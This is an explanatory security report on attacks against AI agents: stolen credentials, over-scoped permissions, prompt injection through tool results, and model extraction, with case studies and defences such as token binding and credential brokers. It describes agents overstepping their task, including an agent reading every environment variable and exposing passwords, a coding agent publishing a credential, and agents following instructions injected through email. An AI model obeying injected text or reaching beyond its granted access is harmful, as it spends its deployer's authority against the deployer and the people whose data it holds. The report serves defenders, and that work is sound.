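# Attack vectors for AI-assisted intrusion: compromised credentials, over-scoped API access, prompt injection into tool use, and model extraction

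## AI agents, their tools and the four attack vectors

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as writing text. Unlike a plain chatbot, which can only answer, an agent can search a mailbox, change a database record or pay an invoice, because the organisation using it has connected the model to its own systems and given it permission to act there. This makes agents useful to businesses, but they also attract intruders because they already have access to things worth stealing and much of what they read comes from strangers.

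An attack vector is a route by which someone gets at a system they have no right to use. There are four in this report. With compromised credentials, the attacker has obtained a password, key or other proof of identity and uses it to pose as its owner. With over-scoped API access, an agent has more permission than its task requires (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another). Prompt injection into tool use happens when an agent reads text from an untrusted source, such as an email, and the model follows instructions in it as though they came from the agent's user. In model extraction, someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters, the numbers fixed in training, or to train another model to behave like it.

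People use the phrase "AI-assisted intrusion" for two kinds of attack. In the first, the AI system is the way in, as when an outsider reaches a company's data through an agent the company has installed. In the second, the intruder uses AI to find weak points in a target that may run no AI at all. The first is the main subject here, though one attacker can do both. Model extraction fits the phrase only loosely, since it doesn't require entering an organisation's network. It belongs with the other vectors because it also involves an outsider using an AI system's normal interface against its owner.

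### The agent loop

Suppose a small wholesaler gives its office manager an AI assistant. The assistant reads the manager's email and calendar and the firm's customer database. It can send messages in the manager's name and make payments of up to 200 euros. The wholesaler is the deployer, the organisation that connects a model to its own data and tools. It buys access to the model from a provider, the company that runs the model.

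One Monday the manager asks the assistant to pay the cleaning company's latest invoice and tell them the money is on its way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the working of an agent into six steps, and the manager's request would pass through them like this:

1. The instructions arrive. The assistant's software puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the manager's request into the context, which is all the text the model reads at one step.
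2. Some agents then fetch relevant documents from a store of reference material, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Here that might be the firm's rules on payments.
3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do next. Like retrieval, this is optional.
4. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters: search the mailbox, sender the cleaning company, past seven days.
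5. Ordinary software executes the tool call. It attaches the credential for the mailbox and sends the request to the mail server.
6. The result, say the text of three emails, goes into the context, and the loop returns to step 2.

On the next pass, the context includes the invoice, and the model proposes a payment. On the pass after that, it proposes a message to the cleaning company. The loop stops when the model produces a plain reply instead of a tool call.

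The model itself only ever produces text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes what happens when a model has no tools: it suggests a list of steps and the user becomes its hands, opening the calendar and sending the email. In an agent, software takes over that job and does it with whatever authority the deployer has granted. The mail server therefore receives the same kind of request, with the same credential, whether the manager's wishes lie behind it or a stranger's, and it has no means of telling which. (Security engineers call a program with legitimate authority a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority leads the program to use it for them.)

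An agent also holds everything it reads in a single context, whereas a conventional program can take commands and data through separate channels. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as somewhere in between. Developers put separators between these parts, but the model still processes them as one sequence, which makes prompt injection possible. The untrusted part of the office assistant's context is large, and anyone who knows the manager's email address can add to it.

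Real agents are often more elaborate. On 1 May 2026 six government agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it with a warning about privilege escalation (a program or person gaining more access than anyone meant to give) and gaps in accountability. According to TechInformed, the systems covered by the guidance combine a language model with tools, data sources, memory and planning, and some can create sub-agents that carry out part of a task without a person continuously involved. If the wholesaler's assistant had a sub-agent for payments, text from an email could reach the sub-agent in a message from the main agent, with no sign of where the text came from.

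### Who is asking, and what they may do

The mail server checks who is making each request (authentication) and what they are allowed to do (authorisation). The office manager can prove who they are and still have no right to read the director's mail.

Programs prove their identity with credentials. The simplest is the API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer, whose software includes it in every request. An API key usually identifies an account but not the person or program using it, and many keys stay valid until somebody cancels them. Such a key is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever presents it, so a thief can use it as easily as the owner can.

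OAuth, a widely used standard, lets the manager give the assistant access to the mailbox without handing over the password. The manager logs in at an authorisation server, typically run by the mail company, and approves a list of permissions. That server then issues a token, which the assistant's software presents with each request. The mail server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the action. A token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits, such as reading mail, or both reading and sending it. Like an API key, an OAuth token is commonly a bearer token, but it tends to expire sooner, and its owner can withdraw it without changing a password.

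None of these checks examines the purpose of a request. If the payment service has issued a token for payments of up to 200 euros, a request to pay a fraudulent invoice for 180 euros passes authentication and authorisation just as a request to pay the cleaning company's invoice does.

The wholesaler's assistant depends on four credentials: an OAuth token for mail and calendar, an API key for the customer database, a token for the payment service, and an API key for the model provider. The model provider's key is easy to overlook because it doesn't give access to the wholesaler's own systems, but the provider bills the wholesaler for anyone's use of it.

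Connecting a model to each service separately takes a good deal of custom programming, so Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to provide a common method. A program called a server sits in front of a tool and lists the tool's actions, and a client inside the agent's software passes the model's tool calls to the server. An earlier version of the MCP specification has clients make requests to restricted servers on behalf of "resource owners", which in the example would be the manager or the wholesaler. It left authorisation optional. Under it, a server that the agent reaches over the web should follow the protocol's authorisation procedure, while a server on the same machine should take its credentials from the environment, that is, from the computer's settings. The revision of 28 July 2026 requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1,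 a consolidated and stricter version of OAuth (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

For defenders, this means an agent's credentials may be stored in several places, some of them on an employee's laptop. MCP governs how an agent obtains and presents a token, but people must decide how much the token should permit.

### What each attack needs

The attackers behind the four vectors begin from very different positions.

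| Vector | What the attacker must have at the start | Assumption abused | What the attacker gains | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised credentials | A working key, token, password or session cookie | Whoever presents a credential is its rightful holder | Everything the credential permits, with no need to go through the model | Mainly the deployer, and the people whose data it holds |
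| Over-scoped API access | Some other means of using or steering the agent's access | If a token permits an action, the task needs it | A wider reach than the task would ever have required | Mainly the deployer, and the people whose data it holds |
| Prompt injection into tool use | The ability to place text where the agent will read it | An instruction in the context comes from someone entitled to give it | Tool calls made with the agent's own authority | Mainly the deployer, and the people whose data it holds |
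| Model extraction | The ability to query the model, often through an ordinary paid account | A customer who sends queries only wants the answers | Some of the model's parameters, or another model that behaves like it | Mainly the provider |

Someone who has stolen the wholesaler's database key can read customer records from their own computer without going through the assistant. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests, or forbidding them in the system prompt, therefore does not prevent this attack.

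In prompt injection, the attacker needs no credential because the assistant has already logged in. The attacker writes an email containing instructions. If the model follows them, the assistant's software attaches the right token to the request, and the mail server or payment service accepts it as genuine. If the wholesaler changed every password and key, the same email would be just as dangerous once the assistant had its new credentials.

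Over-scoped access is more a weakness than an attack, and a firm can have it for years without loss. It increases the damage that an attack or a mistake can do. Suppose the assistant only looks up customers' addresses, but its database key can also export and delete the whole table. Anyone who steals the key, or gets the model to follow an injected instruction, can then export or delete the table. The assistant can also do this without an attacker if the model misreads a request.

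In these three cases the deployer bears most of the loss. The wholesaler loses money and has to tell its customers that a stranger has their details. In model extraction, the provider loses its exclusive hold on something that was expensive to train, and the wholesaler may never hear about it. The division is not always this clear. A deployer that trains its own model and opens it to the public is in the provider's position, and a provider whose models become known for obeying injected text will presumably lose customers. Still, the division helps explain why advice for organisations that adopt agents says so little about extraction. According to TechInformed, the joint government guidance sorts its risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, and none of those categories clearly covers the copying of a model.

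### The vectors in OWASP's lists

Security teams often classify risks using ranked lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Two of these lists are relevant to agents. OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after work by more than 100 contributors. OWASP (2026) dates the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications to 3 August 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security company Invicti, explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory.

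The names of the agentic categories below come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work on that list. The names of the LLM categories come from *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP. The categories match the four vectors only approximately.

| Vector | Agentic list (December 2025) | LLM list (2026) |
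|---|---|---|
| Compromised credentials | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | No category of its own; partly LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure and LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
| Over-scoped API access | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse; ASI02 Tool Misuse | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| Prompt injection into tool use | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI02 Tool Misuse | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Model extraction | None | Part of LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |

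OWASP's risk names and codes vary between documents. OWASP (2025) called ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its press release the day after publication. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition but means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, so when a vendor's brochure gives only a code, it is worth checking which year's edition it refers to.

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of OWASP's LLM list. For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its usual vote of practitioners against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's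 explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but another possible reason is that vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, and a wholesaler whose assistant followed instructions in a malicious email would often have nothing to file. The low count is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and the first-place ranking rests largely on practitioners' judgement.

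Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has firmer support. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record. Zenity backs the list and sells security for agents, but Invicti gives the same account. The category is broader than over-scoped access, which is mainly a matter of permissions. OWASP traces Excessive Agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and the office assistant could have any one of these problems: a delete function that no task calls for, a token that covers every mailbox in the firm, or the freedom to pay without anyone's approval. The closest category on the agentic list is Tool Misuse, which Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the list's review board, describes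 as an agent using a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its authorised privileges. For example, an assistant misuses its tools without exceeding its permissions if it emails the customer table to an outsider with a token that allows it to read the table and send email.

OWASP covers model extraction under Unbounded Consumption. The 2025 edition of its LLM list dropped model theft as a separate category, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, and moved the subject there. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* described two forms: collecting enough of a model's answers to replicate part of it, and using the answers as synthetic training data for a different model. In the 2026 edition the category still covers the theft of intellectual property through model cloning, alongside attacks that disrupt a service or run up its costs. The grouping makes some sense, because copying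 a model tends to take a lot of queries and a quota can slow it down. But the category's name describes the method better than the harm, since a provider could be paid in full for every query and still lose the model's value.

Stolen credentials fit the lists least well, probably because they are the least specific to AI. The closest category is Identity & Privilege Abuse. According to Resilient Cyber, an agent's identity includes its API keys, OAuth tokens and delegated user sessions (a person's logged-in state, which the agent borrows). But the category is mostly about what agents do with these credentials. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking credentials and access they have inherited. That summary hardly covers a thief who copies the database key from the office manager's laptop and never goes near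 the assistant. The LLM list deals with credentials as something that can leak. Under Hidden Context Exposure, SC Media reports, OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover system prompts and other hidden instructions, and to keep keys and tokens out of them.

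## Compromised credentials

A compromised credential is a valid credential that an unauthorized person has obtained. The service that receives it cannot tell the thief from the owner, so the thief needs only to use it before someone revokes it.

Stolen passwords and keys were a problem before AI agents existed. Agents add to it because each one needs several credentials to be useful, and those credentials tend to last a long time. Okta's guide *AI agent attack vector* contrasts people, who log in for each session, with agents, which authenticate once and keep running. Okta sells login and access software, so it has an interest in this argument, but ordinary API keys support it because they never require a fresh login.

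### What a thief needs

A theft of this kind succeeds only if four things are true at the same time:

1. A reusable secret exists. An API key, a password, a session cookie and an OAuth token all qualify. A login code that works once does not.
2. The attacker can read it, because it is in a file, log, message or database that they have broken into or that somebody has published by mistake.
3. It is still valid when the attacker tries it.
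4. Nothing ties it to its rightful holder, as is the case with any bearer token.

A defender can stop the thief by removing any one of these conditions, but most controls only weaken a condition. For example, if a key expires after an hour, a thief who steals it can still use it until then.

Leaked credentials often keep working for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public GitHub repositories. On 27 and 28 July 2026, the company, which makes software for finding leaked secrets, tested each candidate credential with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. The median working credential had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

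That two-year median is not the lifespan of a typical leaked key, because the snapshot of the code closed on 7 August 2025 and the scan could only find keys that had already survived for almost a year. It missed all those whose owners had cancelled them promptly. The scan also covered every kind of credential, not just those used with AI. Still, half a million working keys were in public view, where anyone could look for them.

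### Where agent systems keep secrets

An agent's software usually reads its keys from a configuration file when it starts. On a developer's computer, this is often a plain text file in the project folder, and a developer who publishes the project without excluding the file also publishes the keys.

Coding agents, which write and run software, have created new files that can expose credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs certain commands. If the developer tells it not to ask again, it saves the approval in a local settings file, along with any password in the command. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these local files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in the projects' past versions, shared settings files and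 stored transcripts of agent chats, for a total of 2,282. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) gives a higher total of 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords, in 1,994 repositories.

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) gives the widest count of leaked AI keys. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, searched billions of commits (saved changes to code) on public GitHub for hardcoded secrets, which are credentials written directly into code or its settings. It found 29 million new ones in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to The Hacker News (2026). GitGuardian attributed 1,275,105 of these to AI services, a rise of 81%, including 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer.

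Public commits rose by 43% over the same year. Leaked secrets as a whole grew more slowly than commits, while leaked AI keys grew almost twice as fast as commits. Much of the difference probably arises because more programs now call a model and need a key to do so. The count doesn't show how many of the publicly exposed keys anyone stole or used. It also leaves out private repositories, which GitGuardian found to be six times as likely to contain a hardcoded secret.

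According to a summary of the same report on the developer news site daily.dev, MCP configuration files accounted for 24,008 of the exposed secrets, and 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%. The agent may not be the cause of this gap, because people may well use coding agents most for quick new projects, where developers were always inclined to paste a key into the code and remove it later.

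Since February 2024, GitHub has tried to prevent such leaks by blocking uploads of recognised secrets to public repositories by default, though developers can override the block. Truffle Security found that this roughly halved the rate at which recognised credentials reached public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials in its scan had a form that the default block lets through. For example, the block lets through keys for Google's Gemini models because they begin with the same characters as Google Maps keys, which developers are supposed to put in web pages.

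Logs can also expose credentials, because a record of a request can easily include the key sent with it. NEAR AI (2026), a company that hosts models and agents, reported that an intruder entered one of its servers through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and then reached other internal systems. The intruder retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. Logs contained two customers' API keys, which NEAR AI revoked.

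Secrets can also enter the model's context. A well-built agent doesn't need them there, because ordinary software attaches the credential after the model has produced its tool call. But a user may paste a password into a request, or the agent may open a file that contains one. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings the operating system keeps for programs. These included live passwords. No attacker was involved, though an attacker can also lead an agent to reveal its credentials. Once a password is in the context, the agent's software sends it to the model provider again at every later step, and the password may remain in a stored transcript long after the task ends.

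Other companies store some of a firm's credentials. When the wholesaler connects an outside app to its mailbox, the app's vendor keeps the token. AI gateways, which pass requests from many applications to many model providers, concentrate the same weakness because they need a key for every provider. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), an analysis for Microsoft, describes attacks in which intruders exploited LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, and harvested credentials.

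### Theft of a key to the model

The consequences of a theft depend on which of the wholesaler's credentials the thief has. The key for the model provider lets the thief run the model at the wholesaler's expense but gives no access to the wholesaler's own systems. The other three credentials do give that access, and a thief who has them may have no interest in the model.

Security companies call the unauthorised use of someone else's model access LLMjacking. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign whose operators searched for exposed models and MCP servers, checked that the access worked, and sold it. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, had set up honeypots, decoy systems that look like exposed AI services, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reports that sellers offered access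 through an underground marketplace on Telegram and Discord and took payment by PayPal and cryptocurrency.

The 35,000 sessions show that criminals look for this access systematically. Every session hit a decoy, so the figure does not show how much access they obtained. It is also not a count of stolen keys, because a service left open to the internet may not require a key.

The victim's main loss is the bill, which a spending limit on the account can contain. Sysdig warns that someone who buys access to a compromised MCP server may also be able to reach the files and databases behind it. Stolen accounts also let people query a model anonymously, as do accounts opened under false identities, which people have used to copy models.

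### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The best-documented theft of credentials that an AI product held for its customers took place in August 2025. The product was Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Each had done so by approving an OAuth token that gave Drift access to its Salesforce account.

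The intruder breached Salesloft first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account, which drew on an investigation by Google's subsidiary Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

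*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From as early as 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. On 9 August they also used tokens from a separate Drift email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google was aware of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

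Google judged that the intruder's main aim was to collect more credentials. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Sales and support records presumably contain these because people paste them in when they ask for help. A company whose customer list was stolen could therefore have had its cloud credentials stolen too. Google told affected companies to search the exported data for secrets and replace any they found.

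Salesforce accepted the intruder's tokens because they were valid, so the intruder did not need to message the chatbot or, according to Google, exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that customers thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, when in practice they were trusting Salesloft's cloud, where the tokens were kept. That seems right, and it applies to any agent that a vendor hosts.

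Parts of the story are unclear. When Salesloft published its findings in September, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, how they moved from there to AWS, or why the tokens were stored where they were. In SpecterOps' reconstruction, Salesloft kept deployment secrets (credentials for installing software on its servers) in GitHub, so whoever controlled the GitHub account could reach AWS. The damage also extended beyond Salesloft's first assessment, which indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

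### The prompts stolen from AI hosting firms

In November 2026, news broke of thefts from a different part of the supply chain. Inference providers, or hosting firms, run models on their own computers and sell access to the models. An agent's entire context passes through such a firm at each step the model takes. It may also pass through a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many hosting firms.

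*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment by the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web links and decoy credentials, including AWS keys. The AWS keys belonged to empty accounts, so any use of one meant that somebody had read the prompt it came from (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

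The decoys exposed intruders at three hosting firms. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the firms knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account of the largest breach. During a few short periods in late October, the attacker copied every request that Dragos sent to the firm, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. The firm had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it entered the firm's systems.

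The stolen prompts did expose secrets, at least the planted ones. The attacker extracted the keys, tested some within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add new users to keep access. It is less clear whether the attacker also found working credentials that belonged to real customers. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attacker copied real requests too, since the firms processed these alongside the decoys. But Dragos put a credential in every decoy prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary prompts contain one. Dragos's count of breached firms is a minimum, because a thief who reads a decoy but never uses its credential leaves no trace.

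An incident at the hosting firm Together AI comes closest to an answer about real customers. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) tells customers that the incident involved some of the prompts they had submitted in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, sets out how it happened:

1. Together AI had kept samples of customers' prompts for software testing in a private repository.
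2. One of its AI coding agents put a credential for that repository into the company's public code.
3. Automated scanning caught the mistake, and the company undid the change, but someone had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples.
4. That person searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested the ones they found.

Five of the credentials they tested were Dragos decoys. In late November, Together AI was still reviewing whether the samples included real credentials.

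Some customers had asked for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider should not store prompts after processing them. The setting did not protect these customers from an intruder who copied requests as they arrived.

Other leaks involved no break-in. On a marketplace for model access, some sellers offered the lowest prices and logged the traffic that passed through them. One seller, using a home internet connection in France, manually tried to log in with passwords from two prompts and tested several planted AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a router whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. Because of such forwarding, a firm may not know who reads its prompts even if it has carefully checked its hosting company.

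On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. Some of the withdrawals were only a precaution, and the company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It had not named the removed providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so customers could not tell from the announcement whether these were the three providers that had been breached.

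### Short lifetimes and fast revocation

The simplest way to limit the use of a stolen credential is to make it expire quickly. Suppose the wholesaler's database issues keys that last 90 days, and someone copies the current key on day 10. If nobody notices, the thief can read customer records for another 80 days. If the database issues one-hour tokens instead, a stolen token works only for the rest of its hour, which is 30 minutes on average if the theft is equally likely at any moment.

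Short token lifetimes help most with secrets left in old files, logs and transcripts. A one-hour token in a chat transcript from last month no longer works. Short lifetimes help less against an attacker watching live traffic, because software can try a token within seconds and an hour is long enough to copy a customer table.

Having to log in again every hour would annoy the office manager, so an OAuth authorisation server often also issues a refresh token. The assistant's software sends this to the server whenever it needs a new one-hour access token. A refresh token may be valid for months. If the thief copies it as well, they can keep obtaining new access tokens, and the short lifetime of each one gives the wholesaler almost no protection.

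| What the thief copies on day 10 | When it stops working if nobody notices | Time the thief has |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day API key, issued on day 0 | Day 90 | 80 days |
| A one-hour access token | The end of that hour | 30 minutes on average, 60 at most |
| A one-hour access token and a 90-day refresh token, issued on day 0 | Day 90 | 80 days |

The Hacker News reported in 2025 that the intruder in the Drift case took both kinds. Authorisation servers have two partial defences. They can require the client to prove its identity with a secret before using a refresh token, although an intruder inside a vendor's systems may find that secret too. They can also replace the refresh token after each use and cancel the old one. If the thief and the assistant then both present the same old token, the server can detect the reuse and cut off both.

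Revocation ends a credential's validity early. In the Drift case, the revocation on 20 August came 12 days after the first known theft. With the same delay, a thief who took the wholesaler's 90-day key on day 10 would have had access until day 22, which is 12 days instead of 80. Twelve days was still enough time for the Drift intruder to export data from a large number of companies.

Stolen credentials often stay valid because someone has to notice the theft, know which credential to revoke and be willing to break whatever depends on it. GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 had not been revoked by 2026. GitHub passes leaked tokens on to many of the companies that issued them but, as Truffle Security points out, does not require those companies to revoke them. Developers sometimes delete a leaked key from their code without revoking it, so any copies other people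 have made still work.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends that organisations record every token when they create it and give every AI identity an owner. They should also authorise automatic revocation in advance for when there is strong evidence of exposure, and rehearse it by actually revoking a credential. For a firm as small as the wholesaler, this could be a one-page list of its four credentials, saying where each is stored and how to cancel it. Decoys like those of Dragos can help a firm notice a theft sooner, because nobody has any reason to use a fake key, so any use of it is a fairly reliable warning.

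### Tokens bound to their holder

A thief can use a stolen bearer token because the service requires nothing else for access. Two standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, address this by tying the token to a private key, a secret number that the client uses to sign messages and never shares. The service can check a signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret.

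RFC 8705, published in 2020, relies on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. Under RFC 8705 the client also presents one and proves it holds the certificate's private key. The authorisation server attaches a fingerprint of the certificate to the token, and the service compares that fingerprint with the certificate on the connection. A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot make the two match.

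RFC 9449, published in 2023, achieves something similar without client certificates, which many organisations find awkward to manage. Its method has the name DPoP, for "demonstrating proof of possession". With the wholesaler's assistant it would go like this:

1. The assistant's software creates a private key and a public key.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs a short message with the private key. The authorisation server issues a token linked to the fingerprint of the public key.
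3. With every request to the mail server, the software sends the token and a newly signed proof. The proof states the type of request, the address it is going to and the time, and contains a fingerprint of the token.
4. The mail server checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the one linked to the token, and confirms that the proof is recent and fits this particular request.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't complete step 3. Copying an old proof as well is of little use, because each proof works only for one kind of request to one address and soon expires. A server can also require each proof to include a value it has just issued. The same binding can protect refresh tokens, which a thief could otherwise use to get new access tokens after the short-lived ones expire.

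Binding works as long as the thief gets the token without the private key. Special hardware can keep the key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the machine can still use that hardware to sign requests while they have access. It is therefore hard to say whether bound tokens would have stopped the Drift thefts. If the intruder took the tokens from a database and the private key was stored elsewhere, Salesforce would have refused them. If the intruder controlled the systems that ran Drift, they might have been able to use the key too. Binding also requires the service that receives the token to support one of these standards, and a service that accepts only API keys does not.

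### Fewer secrets to steal

The best place to start may be the first condition, that a reusable secret exists. Under workload identity, a program has no stored key. It runs on a platform, such as a company's cloud account, that can already identify it. When the program needs access to a database, it requests a short-lived, signed statement of its identity from the platform. The database, or an authorisation server in front of it, checks the platform's signature and issues a short-lived token.

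With this arrangement, developers have no long-lived key to leave in a settings file. After its incident, Together AI moved to "keyless access where supported", in Faisal's words, and to credentials with a narrower scope or shorter life elsewhere. If its private repository had accepted only workload identity, the coding agent would have had no lasting credential to put in the public code. However, many services still offer only keys, and an intruder running their own code inside the program can request a statement of identity from the platform just as the program does.

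When a key is necessary, the remaining option is to keep it away from attackers. Red Canary, a security company, advises storing keys in a secrets manager, a service built for the purpose, and scanning code, logs and software packages for leaked keys. The secrets manager also needs protection. The thief in the largest of the Dragos breaches used the stolen AWS keys to look for this kind of store, and if the accounts had been real, one exposed key might have given access to all the others.

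A credential broker is a separate program that sits between an agent and the services it uses, and keeps credentials out of the model's context. The model produces a tool call that names an action, such as looking up a customer, but contains no key. The broker checks that the agent may use that service, adds the credential, sends the request, and removes anything secret from the result before passing it back. The credential therefore can't appear in a transcript or in prompts that an intruder copies from a hosting firm.

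For an assistant like the wholesaler's, this is only a stricter version of what the agent's software should do anyway. It makes a bigger difference for coding agents, which can open files and run commands on the machine where they work. The assistant that Udinmwen describes found passwords because they were on the same computer. If the developer had kept them with a broker on another machine, the assistant could have read every variable without finding a password. However, a broker can't help with a password that the user pastes into the chat.

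A broker also gathers many keys in one place, as an AI gateway does, and the attacks on LiteLLM show that intruders target such places. An attacker who can impersonate the agent to the broker doesn't even need to steal the keys, because the broker will attach them to the attacker's requests. A broker is probably still an improvement for most deployers, because one well-guarded program is easier to watch than a dozen laptops, and the deployer can cut off a misbehaving agent's access in one place without replacing every key.

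All these controls deal with a credential that has left its rightful holder, and have no effect when the holder itself makes a harmful request. If an injected instruction leads the wholesaler's assistant to pay a fraudulent invoice, the request carries a fresh token and a correct signature, so the payment service correctly verifies that it came from the assistant. How much an agent can do in such a case depends on what its credentials permit.

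## Over-scoped API access

Over-scoped access is permission beyond what a task requires. It makes no difference unless something else goes wrong, such as a theft, an injected instruction or a misunderstanding. The extent of the access then determines how much harm is possible.

Over-scoped access is harder to notice than a stolen key, which may show up as a strange login or a surprising bill. An unused permission leaves nothing in the logs, and the person who granted it has no reason to think about it again.

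### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The two main ideas here are much older than AI agents. The first is the principle of least privilege, which *The "PRINCIPLE OF LEAST PRIVILEGE" AND MULTICS* (Saltzer, 1973) credits to David Edwards of the US National Security Agency. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for designing secure systems and says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

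They wrote that least privilege primarily limits the damage from an accident or error, so their main reason for it had little to do with attackers. It also makes investigation easier. If only one of the wholesaler's programs can delete customer records, investigators only have to examine that program when records disappear.

The term "confused deputy" comes from a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes,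 and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the request came from the compiler, which had permission to write there.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the customer's, and no way to specify which it was using. The office assistant is in much the same position. It has standing tokens from the wholesaler and a request from the manager, but when it calls the payment service, nothing in the call connects the tokens to the manager's request.

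Least privilege would have only partly protected Tymshare. The compiler needed to write to one file but had permission to write to a whole directory. With permission to write only to the statistics file, it couldn't have overwritten the billing records. But Hardy notes that the statistics file needs protection too, and a customer could still have led the compiler to overwrite it. Narrow permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but it can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it has.

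Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them.

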